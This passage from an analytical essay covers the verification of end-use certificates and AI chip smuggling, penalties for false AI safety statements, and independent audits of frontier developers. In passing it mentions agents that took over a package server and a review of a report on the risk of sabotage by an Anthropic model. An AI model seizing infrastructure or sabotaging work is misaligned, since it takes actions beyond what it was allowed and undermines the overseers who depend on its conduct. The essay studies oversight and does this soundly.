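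The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how BIS carries out a check. A specialist picks a shipment from export records and intelligence reports, then notifies the foreign government or the company. An official visits, looks for the goods and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is using the goods as agreed, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the official could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused or had no office at its address. Advance notice helps honest companies find their paperwork in time for the visit, but it also lets dishonest ones prepare.

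### How goods go astray

One way to evade export controls is to invent an end user. In a Florida case, the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people over Nvidia chips sent to China. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors alleged two men had used a fake property company in Tampa as a front. A new company like this has no record of violations, so a watch-list search is unlikely to find it.

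Certificates can also be forged. Mark Bromley and Hugh Griffiths of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned in 2010 that arms dealers had obtained weapons with forged or misused certificates. They argued that exporting governments should authenticate each certificate and treat it as only one part of assessing a sale. Calling the ministry that supposedly signed a certificate can expose a forgery, but it doesn't prevent a genuine buyer from later passing the goods on.

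Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons recovered in war zones, reported in 2017 that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought weapons from eastern European members of the EU and promised in end-use certificates not to re-export them without permission. Many of the weapons went to Syrian opposition forces anyway, and Islamic State captured or otherwise acquired some of them. One anti-tank weapon reached Islamic State within about two months of leaving its factory. The certificates were genuine and the signatories were friendly governments, so a check for forged papers or shell companies would have found nothing wrong.

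The United States has similar trouble with recipients of its own arms. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents in which foreign partners might have broken the terms of American arms transfers, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. Many of the incidents may have been minor, but GAO found that the State Department could not show it had decided whether most known incidents met the legal test for reporting.

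An inspection abroad also needs the host government's cooperation. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company concerned on its Unverified List, and after another 60 days on the Entity List, which brings much stricter licensing. Companies sometimes obstruct checks themselves. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) put an Indian firm on the Entity List for diverting goods to Russia, or trying to, and for evasive behaviour that prevented checks or made them inaccurate.

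Inspectors may also have conflicts of interest. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS had no dedicated staff for checks on firearms in the regions with the highest risk of diversion, so it might ask Commerce's trade-promotion staff to do them. Someone who had introduced an American gun maker to a foreign distributor could later have to investigate that distributor, and an unfavourable finding could end the sales they had helped to arrange.

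### What the checks find

The Inspector General's audit covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. BIS rated 544 favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). Unverified checks, in which BIS could not establish where the goods were or whether the buyer was genuine, were more than twice as common as unfavourable ones.

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme does similar checks on exports of weapons and military equipment. It closed more than 350 cases in the 2025 fiscal year and rated 27% unfavourable, down from over a third the year before. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate (55 cases). In 20 cases, officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods. Commerce would call many of these cases "unverified", so Blue Lantern's 27% is more fairly compared with the 20% of Commerce's checks that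 were not favourable.

Blue Lantern's unfavourable rate for South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50% in a year, while Europe's fell from 41% to 22%. South and Central Asia accounted for only about 4% of the checks begun in 2025, or roughly 16, so a few cases can change its rate considerably.

A check is useful only if somebody acts on the result. Commerce's rules require specialists to put every party with an unverified check on a watch list, but they never added 15 of the 94 and took more than a year to add 23 others. They added 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One company had not answered the request for a check and had no premises at its supposed location in Hong Kong. The inspecting official recommended it for the public Unverified List, but no one nominated it. BIS attributed this to staff turnover.

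The records were also incomplete. Of the 157 checks the auditors examined in detail, 111 lacked shipping papers or other evidence in the central system. For seven, staff could not find any supporting documents, including the inspector's own report. Supervisors therefore sometimes approved ratings without seeing the inspector's evidence.

The auditors complained that BIS checks less than 1% of exported items a year. BIS reasonably replied that most American exports, such as farm products, fall outside its authority or pose little risk. But it also declined to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a numerical target would encourage rushed inspections. During the audited period, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad.

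### The overall rate of diversion

BIS argued that its checks were effective because almost 20% of those concerning Russia and Belarus were not favourable. This shows that staff can find suspicious buyers, but it does not mean that 20% of exports are diverted, because staff chose to check shipments that looked risky.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 shipments look suspicious, and BIS checks all of these and no others. It finds that buyers diverted 100 of them.

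| | Other buyers mostly honest | Other buyers often cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion among 500 suspicious shipments | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Diversion among 9,500 other shipments | 19 (0.2%) | 475 (5%) |
| Overall rate | 1.2% | 5.8% |

BIS would see the same results in both columns. The share of bad results would rise if its staff got better at spotting risky shipments, even if diversion stayed the same, and might fall if smugglers got better at looking respectable, even as diversion grew.

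A random sample avoids this. Canada's customs agency uses random checks to measure compliance and targeted ones for known risks, according to Willson International's *Trade Compliance Verifications*. BIS could set aside about 600 of its yearly checks for a random sample of high-risk goods. If 12 of the buyers (2%) had diverted the goods, the true rate for such goods would probably be between 1% and 3.5%. Most of these visits would find nothing, which would make them hard to justify to a budget committee (the same problem arises in the inspection game). They would also miss any diversion that buyers managed to hide.

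### How many AI chips reach China

Most smuggled AI chips do not appear in any official count, so researchers have to infer the total from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips outside China that Chinese customers use over the internet.

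Epoch AI approached the number from two directions. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this for false allegations and for chips that might never have reached China, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had noticed. For that last step it assumed a detection rate of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. (A footnote puts the top of the range at 60%.)

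The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 200,000 of the reported chips did reach China, a detection rate of 25% implies a total of 800,000, whereas a rate of 80% implies 250,000. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the reported chips. In one, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites. The missing chips may not have been smuggled, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

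On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024 it assumed roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the Chinese side.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
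|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) published the earliest of these estimates, about 140,000 chips of various kinds in 2024. The other two do not independently confirm it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its Chinese-side estimate. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

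Even so, the amounts are clearly large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate would be nearly a quarter of that, though Epoch AI's own comparison puts it at about a third of China's total.

Customs records provide another kind of evidence, and comparing two countries' records takes little effort and no inspector. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An exporter who files a false declaration in one country may have no control over what an importer declares in the other. However, two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as how each treats goods in transit, and Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling.

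### Inspections that saw replicas

The other large case in Epoch AI's count concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes charges against a co-founder who sat on the board, a manager in the Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers, with false documents naming that company as the end user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

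Super Micro had a compliance team whose job was to prevent this, and the team audited the buyer's stock in August 2025. According to the indictment, the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

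If the allegations are true, the case shows that a site visit can miss a false certificate. Counting boxes doesn't establish that a warehouse holds working AI servers. To verify that, someone has to switch on a sample chosen on the spot and compare the chips' internal identifiers with the manufacturer's records. The case also involves an insider, and a manufacturer's compliance staff will find it hard to question a buyer's certificate if one of the company's own executives is helping to falsify it.

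The alleged amounts in other cases vary widely. In October 2026 police arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a smaller alleged scheme to send millions of dollars' worth of chips through Thailand.

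### What governments have added

Adding inspectors seems to improve compliance. In Ukraine, early reviews by the Pentagon's watchdog found that American officials were failing to keep track of sensitive weapons. The Intercept (2025) reports that compliance improved markedly once the United States added staff and monitored more closely. BIS has also grown, from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, though GAO found that it had no long-term staffing plan. Congress has since funded more export control officers.

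BIS also uses the Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm through a check. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a listed company. For goods that need no licence, they must first get a signed statement from the company saying how it will use them and agreeing to cooperate with future checks. BIS therefore responds to an unverified claim partly by requiring another signed statement. Listing probably has more effect by making suppliers wary than through this extra statement.

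New licence rules also rely on certification. In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened a route for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that the buyer had procedures for screening its own customers. The department also required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips' performance before shipment, but it accepted a promise about what would happen afterwards.

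The rules for other countries have changed more than once. In May 2025 BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to chip exports across most of the world. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the Commerce Department had said advanced chips bound for five countries would need licences, except for US-based companies. A licence requirement gives officials a certificate to examine, but they still need a way to check whether it is true.

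### Chips that report their location

One proposal is to use the chip itself to check where it is. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for stronger enforcement against diversion, as Miller & Chevalier note, and suggested exploring location checks on advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed making these checks compulsory for exports.

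In the best-known design, each chip holds a secret key. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, then

distance ≤ 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* km.

A chip that responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look further away.

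Slow networks make the method less reliable for honest customers. If congestion delays the reply to 40 milliseconds, the check shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km of the server. Placing more servers near customers would help. A more serious weakness is that someone who extracted a chip's key could answer from Malaysia on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. But extraction is difficult, and a smuggler with thousands of chips would have to do it thousands of times. Owners may also disconnect their chips for legitimate reasons. Supporters can reply that a chip that stops responding is a good reason to send an inspector, who would have better evidence than shipping records.

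Objections about privacy and security have come from both the United States and China. Nvidia argued in 2025 that hidden controls in chips would help hackers, and China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected back doors. These worries apply most strongly to a remote off switch. A timed reply does not require access to a customer's data, and it reveals only a rough distance. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could help customers locate their chips. An optional tool is of little use against smugglers, who would leave it off, but its existence weakens the claim that location checks are unworkable.

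The timing servers probably cost little compared with the chips. Lost sales could cost much more if foreign customers came to distrust American hardware and bought elsewhere. It is hard to predict how many would, and the companies making the prediction have an interest in the answer.

Location checks would also leave part of the certificate untested. The cloud company in the opening example promised to serve local banks. Its chips could stay in the right building and answer every timed message while training a model for a customer in China. Renting out computing power like this is generally legal under current American rules, but it would still make the certificate false. Testing the company's promise would require evidence about customers and workloads, which would have to come from other kinds of hardware-based proof.

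### When a claim changes hands

Most of the declarations described so far concern something the declarant still controls. A company that certifies its accounts, for example, can correct them the following year. But the signer of an end-use certificate may later sell the goods, lose them to theft or go bankrupt, and a certificate that was honest when signed then misleads anyone who relies on it.

The risk grows with each transfer. Suppose servers pass from a manufacturer through a distributor, a reseller and a shipping agent to a data centre, and each of the four later holders independently has a 95% chance of honouring the certificate. The chance that all of them do is 0.95^4, or about 81%. A heavier penalty for the original signer would do little to deter a dishonest holder three transfers later in another country. Requiring each new holder to sign a fresh undertaking would at least give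 prosecutors somebody to charge, but a smuggler could sign one falsely, and a single dishonest holder is enough to divert the servers.

Inspecting goods after delivery, and making the next shipment depend on the result, is more effective than relying on a certificate alone. A manufacturer could ship 200 servers, confirm that they are running where the buyer promised, and only then send the next 200. The buyer would have more to lose from diverting servers, and fewer could be diverted under one false certificate. Inspections slow deliveries to honest customers, who may well switch to a supplier with fewer checks.

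Some AI safety claims, like end-use certificates, are made before the item changes hands. A developer may accurately describe the safeguards on a model whose weights it publishes, and a company that downloads the weights may remove those safeguards within hours. The system card would still accurately describe the original model, but anyone using the altered copy would need a new declaration from whoever altered it or a test of the copy itself.

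## Penalties for false statements

A frontier developer, unlike a smuggler's front company, has a known address and assets that a court can reach. To punish a developer for a false declaration, a regulator usually has to prove that the developer made a definite statement, that the statement was materially false, and that the developer knew it was false or failed to take reasonable care.

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "We ran the biology test ten times on the release version, and its best score was 42%." An investigator who finds an eleventh run in the logs, with a score of 60%, has shown that the sentence is false. The falsehood is clearly material if the developer had promised extra safeguards at 50%, but it may not be material if the threshold was 90%. An email to the card's author about the eleventh run would prove that the author knew the sentence was false.

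If the card had said only "We are confident that the model is safe to release", the logs would prove very little, because the developer may really have been confident.

### Forecasts, opinions and vague promises

A developer that promises to hold back a model until safeguards are ready has lied only if it never meant to keep the promise, and outsiders rarely have evidence of what a developer intended. For the same reason, it is hard to punish a developer for a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

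Opinions are slightly more exposed to liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion, such as the fact that nobody had tested the safeguards it praised. Courts treat the vaguest claims, such as "industry-leading safety", as sales talk that no sensible reader relies on.

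A lawyer reviewing a system card therefore has good reason to prefer the sentence about confidence to the one about test scores, even though readers learn much more from the scores.

The relevant laws differ most in what an accuser has to show about the speaker's state of mind:

| Law | State of mind needed for a penalty |
|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | The officer knew the certificate was false |
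| US False Claims Act | The company knew, avoided finding out, or was reckless |
| California's SB 53 | The statement was insincere or unreasonable |
| EU AI Act | The company acted intentionally or negligently |
| US Securities Act, section 11 | None, if the defendant is the company selling the shares |

### Maximum fines and plausible gains

A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day, so making a major release a few days earlier could plausibly be worth $50 million. The table applies the earlier formula, G/(G + F), to a false statement that produces this gain. The state caps come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

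| Regime | Maximum fine | Detection probability needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 98% |
| Later violations in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 94% |
| EU, turnover of $1 billion | $30 million | 63% |
| EU, turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | 14% |

The European fine increases with the company's size but not with how much the company gains from the false statement. If the statement were worth $500 million, the last figure would rise from 14% to 63%.

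Even these figures are too favourable to the state laws, because the formula assumes that a developer caught lying also loses its gain. SB 53's fine doesn't take away profits, so a developer that keeps a $50 million gain and pays a $1 million fine is $49 million better off even if detection is certain. In the EU, a 17% chance of detection would still be enough to deter a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, even if it kept the gain.

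California's cap applies to each violation, and the act does not specify how to count violations. If a court treated a misleading system card as 50 violations, the total fine could reach $50 million, and the threshold would fall to 50%.

Court orders can cost more than fines. If a judge halted sales for 30 days of a model that earned $2 million a day, the developer would lose $60 million, and the Californian threshold would fall from 98% to 45%. If the developer also lost customers worth $100 million, the threshold would fall to 24%. But a judge may hesitate to switch off a model that thousands of businesses use. SB 53 provides only for fines, so California relied on general laws when it sought court orders against OpenAI.

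### Self-scored security in defence contracting

American defence contracting shows what penalties achieve when compliance is rarely checked. Since 2016 contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements. According to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), officials mostly relied on contractors' own statements that they complied.

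From late 2020, contractors also had to score themselves. A perfect score is 110, and each missing safeguard subtracts one, three or five points, so the lowest possible score is −203.

The penalty for lying came from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its loss from a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A company that gained exactly what the government lost would have to pay three times its gain, so a one-in-three chance of detection would be enough to deter it.

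The real chance of an inspection was far lower. By October 2024 the Pentagon's own assessors had examined 357 organisations. A Pentagon official quoted in README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push* said about 80,000 contractors held the sensitive information, so the assessors had examined fewer than one in 200.

#### What inspectors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found deficiencies at all nine contractors it assessed, including weak passwords and unfixed security flaws. The offices that awarded the contracts had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements. README later reported that three-quarters of 220 contractors examined over three years had not put baseline protections in place.

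Neither group was a random sample. The assessors gave priority to contractors on critical programmes and included the largest companies, which can afford security staff, so smaller contractors might have done worse. The failures also don't show that most contractors lied, since some probably misunderstood the 110 technical requirements.

DefenseScoop (2026) reports that LOGZONE, a company in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021 and that government assessors gave it −170 in 2024. The company agreed to pay $507,144, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. The settlement resolved allegations only, and no court found the company liable.

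Other contractors have also settled. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million after years of non-compliance and an inaccurate score, according to Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026). Swiss Automation, a machining company, paid about $420,000, according to Lollar. Honeywell, a larger company, settled for $2 million, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*. These payments may have made other contractors more careful, but LOGZONE's score had been on file for more than two years before the inspection.

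Many contractors did admit to poor security. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. Their average score was 51, up from 33 in 2025, the first year the survey's average was positive. A contractor with a low score had to write a plan for closing the gaps, which may have been easy enough that contractors were willing to report low scores honestly.

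The same survey, conducted in May 2026, found that 65% of contractors were very or extremely confident in their own scores, down from 89% a year earlier. At the time, contractors expected outside assessments to begin that November, and perhaps this led them to examine their claims more closely.

#### The attempt to add outside checks

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, or CMMC, in 2019 to move away from what it called "self-attestation". Under the 2024 version, contractors with the least sensitive information would still assess themselves. Many of those with more sensitive information would need a certificate from an accredited private assessor every three years, and government assessors would examine companies doing the most critical work.

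The self-assessment phase began in November 2025. On 13 July 2026, four months before the private assessments were due to start, the Pentagon suspended them, according to the office of its chief information officer (DoD CIO). The Pentagon's stated reasons included "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages" of assessors (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

There was a real shortage of assessors. According to figures that ACRA, a trade association, attributes to the Pentagon, more than 100,000 companies needed an assessment and there were only about 100 accredited assessors. On a three-year cycle, each assessor would have had to examine more than 330 companies a year. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) had warned four months earlier that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a lack of capacity.

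The cost is harder to establish. According to GAO, the Pentagon estimated in 2021 that each assessment would cost $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. ACRA cites a Small Business Administration estimate of up to about $593,800 per certification. The larger figure may include the cost of improving a company's security as well as checking it.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, argues that self-attestation has already failed. It has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but the inspectors' findings mostly support its argument. A task force has since proposed short- and medium-term changes to the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In the meantime, contractors score themselves again, with occasional government inspections. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* notes that contractors remain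 liable for false scores.

### Exaggerated AI claims and investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has already punished companies for false statements about AI, though these exaggerated what the AI did, not how safe it was. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said they had told clients they were using AI in certain ways "when, in fact, they were not". According to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*, Delphia's share was $225,000, for statements made over four years.

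The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes how the cases have since grown from civil settlements with companies to parallel civil and criminal charges against individual officers. In one case, prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of telling investors that AI completed purchases when workers abroad were completing them by hand.

Such claims are easier to disprove than a developer's assurances about its safeguards, because either software placed an order or a person did.

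Investor liability could still seriously constrain frontier developers as they sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, and the document became public in October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns in the document of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology.

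Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks selling the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives them a reason to question the company's safety claims before the sale. Congress protects many forecasts by listed companies from lawsuits, but not forecasts made in a company's first public offering.

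Share buyers' claims can be far larger than SB 53's fines. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and they lost 10% of their value because a falsehood came to light, buyers could claim up to $2 billion. If the company stood to gain $50 million from the false statement, a detection probability of about 2.4% would be enough to deter it.

But the law compensates only investors, and only for a fall in the share price. A misleading claim about biological safeguards could expose many people to harm without affecting the price, and investors would then have nothing to recover. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about risks to everyone else.

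A company can also protect itself by warning investors broadly that AI might be catastrophic. The warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they were not warned, but it does not disclose which safety tests a model failed.

### How false statements come to light

Employees are the people most likely to know that a system card is wrong. California and Illinois both forbid developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations or serious dangers from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. Such a channel could help with false statements made out of ignorance as well as lies, if a warning like the one OpenAI's staff dismissed in June reaches someone more senior.

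Latham & Watkins explain that whistleblower protection in Illinois covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and California's definition is much the same. These definitions might not cover an infrastructure engineer who finds that agents have taken over a package server, or a contractor who runs the safety tests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments.

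"Illusion" seems too strong, because California's general employment law already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, and a materially false system card would be one. The gap in protection matters most for a worker outside the safety team who reports a danger that involves no breach of the law.

Neither state's AI law offers whistleblowers a reward. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower usually receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. A 30% share of a $1 million fine would be $300,000, which may not persuade someone to risk a career at a frontier developer.

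Rewarding whistleblowers also has drawbacks. Robert Metzger, a lawyer who has advised the Pentagon on cybersecurity, told README that rewards give people a financial motive to accuse contractors, and that the False Claims Act was a poor tool for enforcing cybersecurity. But rewards do seem to produce cases. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* reports that whistleblowers increasingly drive enforcement against contractors.

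A regulator can't count on an insider to report a false statement. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that no insider was involved in the LOGZONE case. A government inspection revealed that the company's cybersecurity score was wrong by 280 points.

In Europe, people can report breaches directly to the AI Office, anonymously if they wish. The EU's whistleblower rules also protect contractors and former staff, a wider group than the American state laws cover. The EU rules would probably be less help to an engineer dismissed from a job in San Francisco.

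Outside watchdogs can notice that a system card lacks a section, as the Midas Project did, but they cannot tell when a card reports ten runs of a biology test and omits an eleventh.

### Lower penalties for confession

A developer is sometimes the first to discover that something it published is false. If reporting the error brings the full fine, the developer has a strong incentive to stay silent.

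Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a regulator can offer a lower penalty for confession without weakening deterrence. The penalty for confessing should be slightly less than the offender would pay on average by staying silent.

Suppose a developer gains $50 million from a false statement and faces a $300 million fine, with a 20% chance of detection. If caught, it loses the gain and pays the fine, a total of $350 million, so staying silent costs it $70 million on average. The developer saves money by confessing if that costs $69 million in total. It still loses money by lying, because $69 million is more than it gained. Confession also saves the regulator the cost of an investigation, and the public learns of the problem sooner.

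A discount for confession works only if the original penalty and the chance of detection are high enough to deter the lie. If the fine is only $1 million, silence costs the developer about $10 million on average, so it will confess only if the total charge for confessing is below that. It could then lie, confess, and still keep at least $40 million.

A developer that makes an honest mistake and corrects it promptly should pay little or no penalty. SB 53 does not guarantee a lower penalty for confessing. Developers may have noticed that OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack in July and that California sued it in November. But OpenAI probably could not have stayed hidden for long, since Hugging Face had already found the address of its server.

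### Liability and silence

Some critics of SB 53's false-statement clause worry that it will lead developers to say less about catastrophic risk, since a company that publishes nothing can't publish anything false. Even an honest developer has some reason to fear an accusation. If a detailed statement has a 5% chance of leading to a mistaken lawsuit costing $40 million, making it costs $2 million on average.

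The usual reply is to pair liability for false statements with a duty to disclose. SB 53 does this by requiring developers to publish frameworks and reports, and a missing document is much easier to detect than a false one. But the penalty for not disclosing has to exceed the expected cost of disclosing. In this example, a $3 million fine for omitting a report would be enough on its own, but a $1 million fine would not.

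A duty to speak also needs to specify what the developer must disclose. Securities law penalizes important omissions, and Anthropic's filing is long, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. A rule requiring developers to report each dangerous-capability test, the number of runs and every score would leave less room for general warnings and give an investigator specific statements to check.

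No such duty covers interviews, blog posts or conference talks, where staff often discuss risks more freely than in a system card. Some staff will probably say less because of the false-statement clause. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should limit this effect if company lawyers trust it.

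## Independent audit

A court can punish a developer for leaving an eleventh biology run out of a system card only after someone finds that run. An independent auditor with access to the developer's logs could find it, perhaps before anyone relies on the card.

### From scope to publication

An audit begins with its *scope*, meaning the claims the auditor will test, the period and models covered, and the standard for judging the claims. A badly chosen scope can make an honest audit useless. An auditor asked only whether the ten reported biology runs took place would clear the false system card, because those runs did take place. The auditor must also be free to ask whether there were other runs.

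The developer then gives the auditor *access*. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. METR could also test the model for ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and supplemented this with a few tests of its own.

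Next the auditor gathers *evidence*. It could look for missing biology runs by comparing the test log with records of computing use, since someone who deleted a run from one might forget to delete it from the other. It could also repeat a few tests without telling the developer in advance which ones.

The auditor then writes and signs a *finding*. If the records are incomplete, the right finding may be that the auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true, which readers should not mistake for a pass.

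The last step is *publication*, which the developer can often influence. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, though METR signed off on the final text. Developers need to be able to correct errors and remove dangerous details, but readers can't tell whether the developer also softened a criticism. METR has sometimes reduced this problem by reviewing two versions of a document. When Anthropic planned changes to a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) published its reviews of both the original and the revised version, so readers could see the original's errors.

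### Following a framework and keeping risk low

A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer does what it promised in its safety framework. A *substantive audit* checks whether those measures keep the risk low. A developer might keep a promise to add extra safeguards to any model that scores at least 50% on a biology test. If a model that scores 45% can already help someone make a weapon, the developer would pass the compliance audit but fail the substantive one.

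Compliance audits are easier than substantive audits because the auditor has a text to compare with the records. Developers have also preferred to offer them, as when Anthropic limited a promised outside review to procedure. A substantive auditor has to judge whether the tests measure the right thing and whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and competent auditors may disagree.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much a compliance audit could miss. The company argued that Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In its original review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. It also found that Anthropic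 had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

METR wrote that, from the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had assessed the risk and published the result would have found nothing wrong.

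### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later.

| What the act requires | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|
| Developer and auditor have no financial interest in each other | Choosing the auditor and paying the fee |
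| The fee does not depend on the audit's results | Hiring a different auditor the next year |
| Access to all materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents | Restricting note-taking and copying, or requiring the auditor to read on site |
| A finding on whether the developer has "substantially complied" | Writing the framework |
| Publication of a summary and the auditor's report within 30 days | Redacting the report |

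The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, but no executive of the developer has to sign anything comparable.

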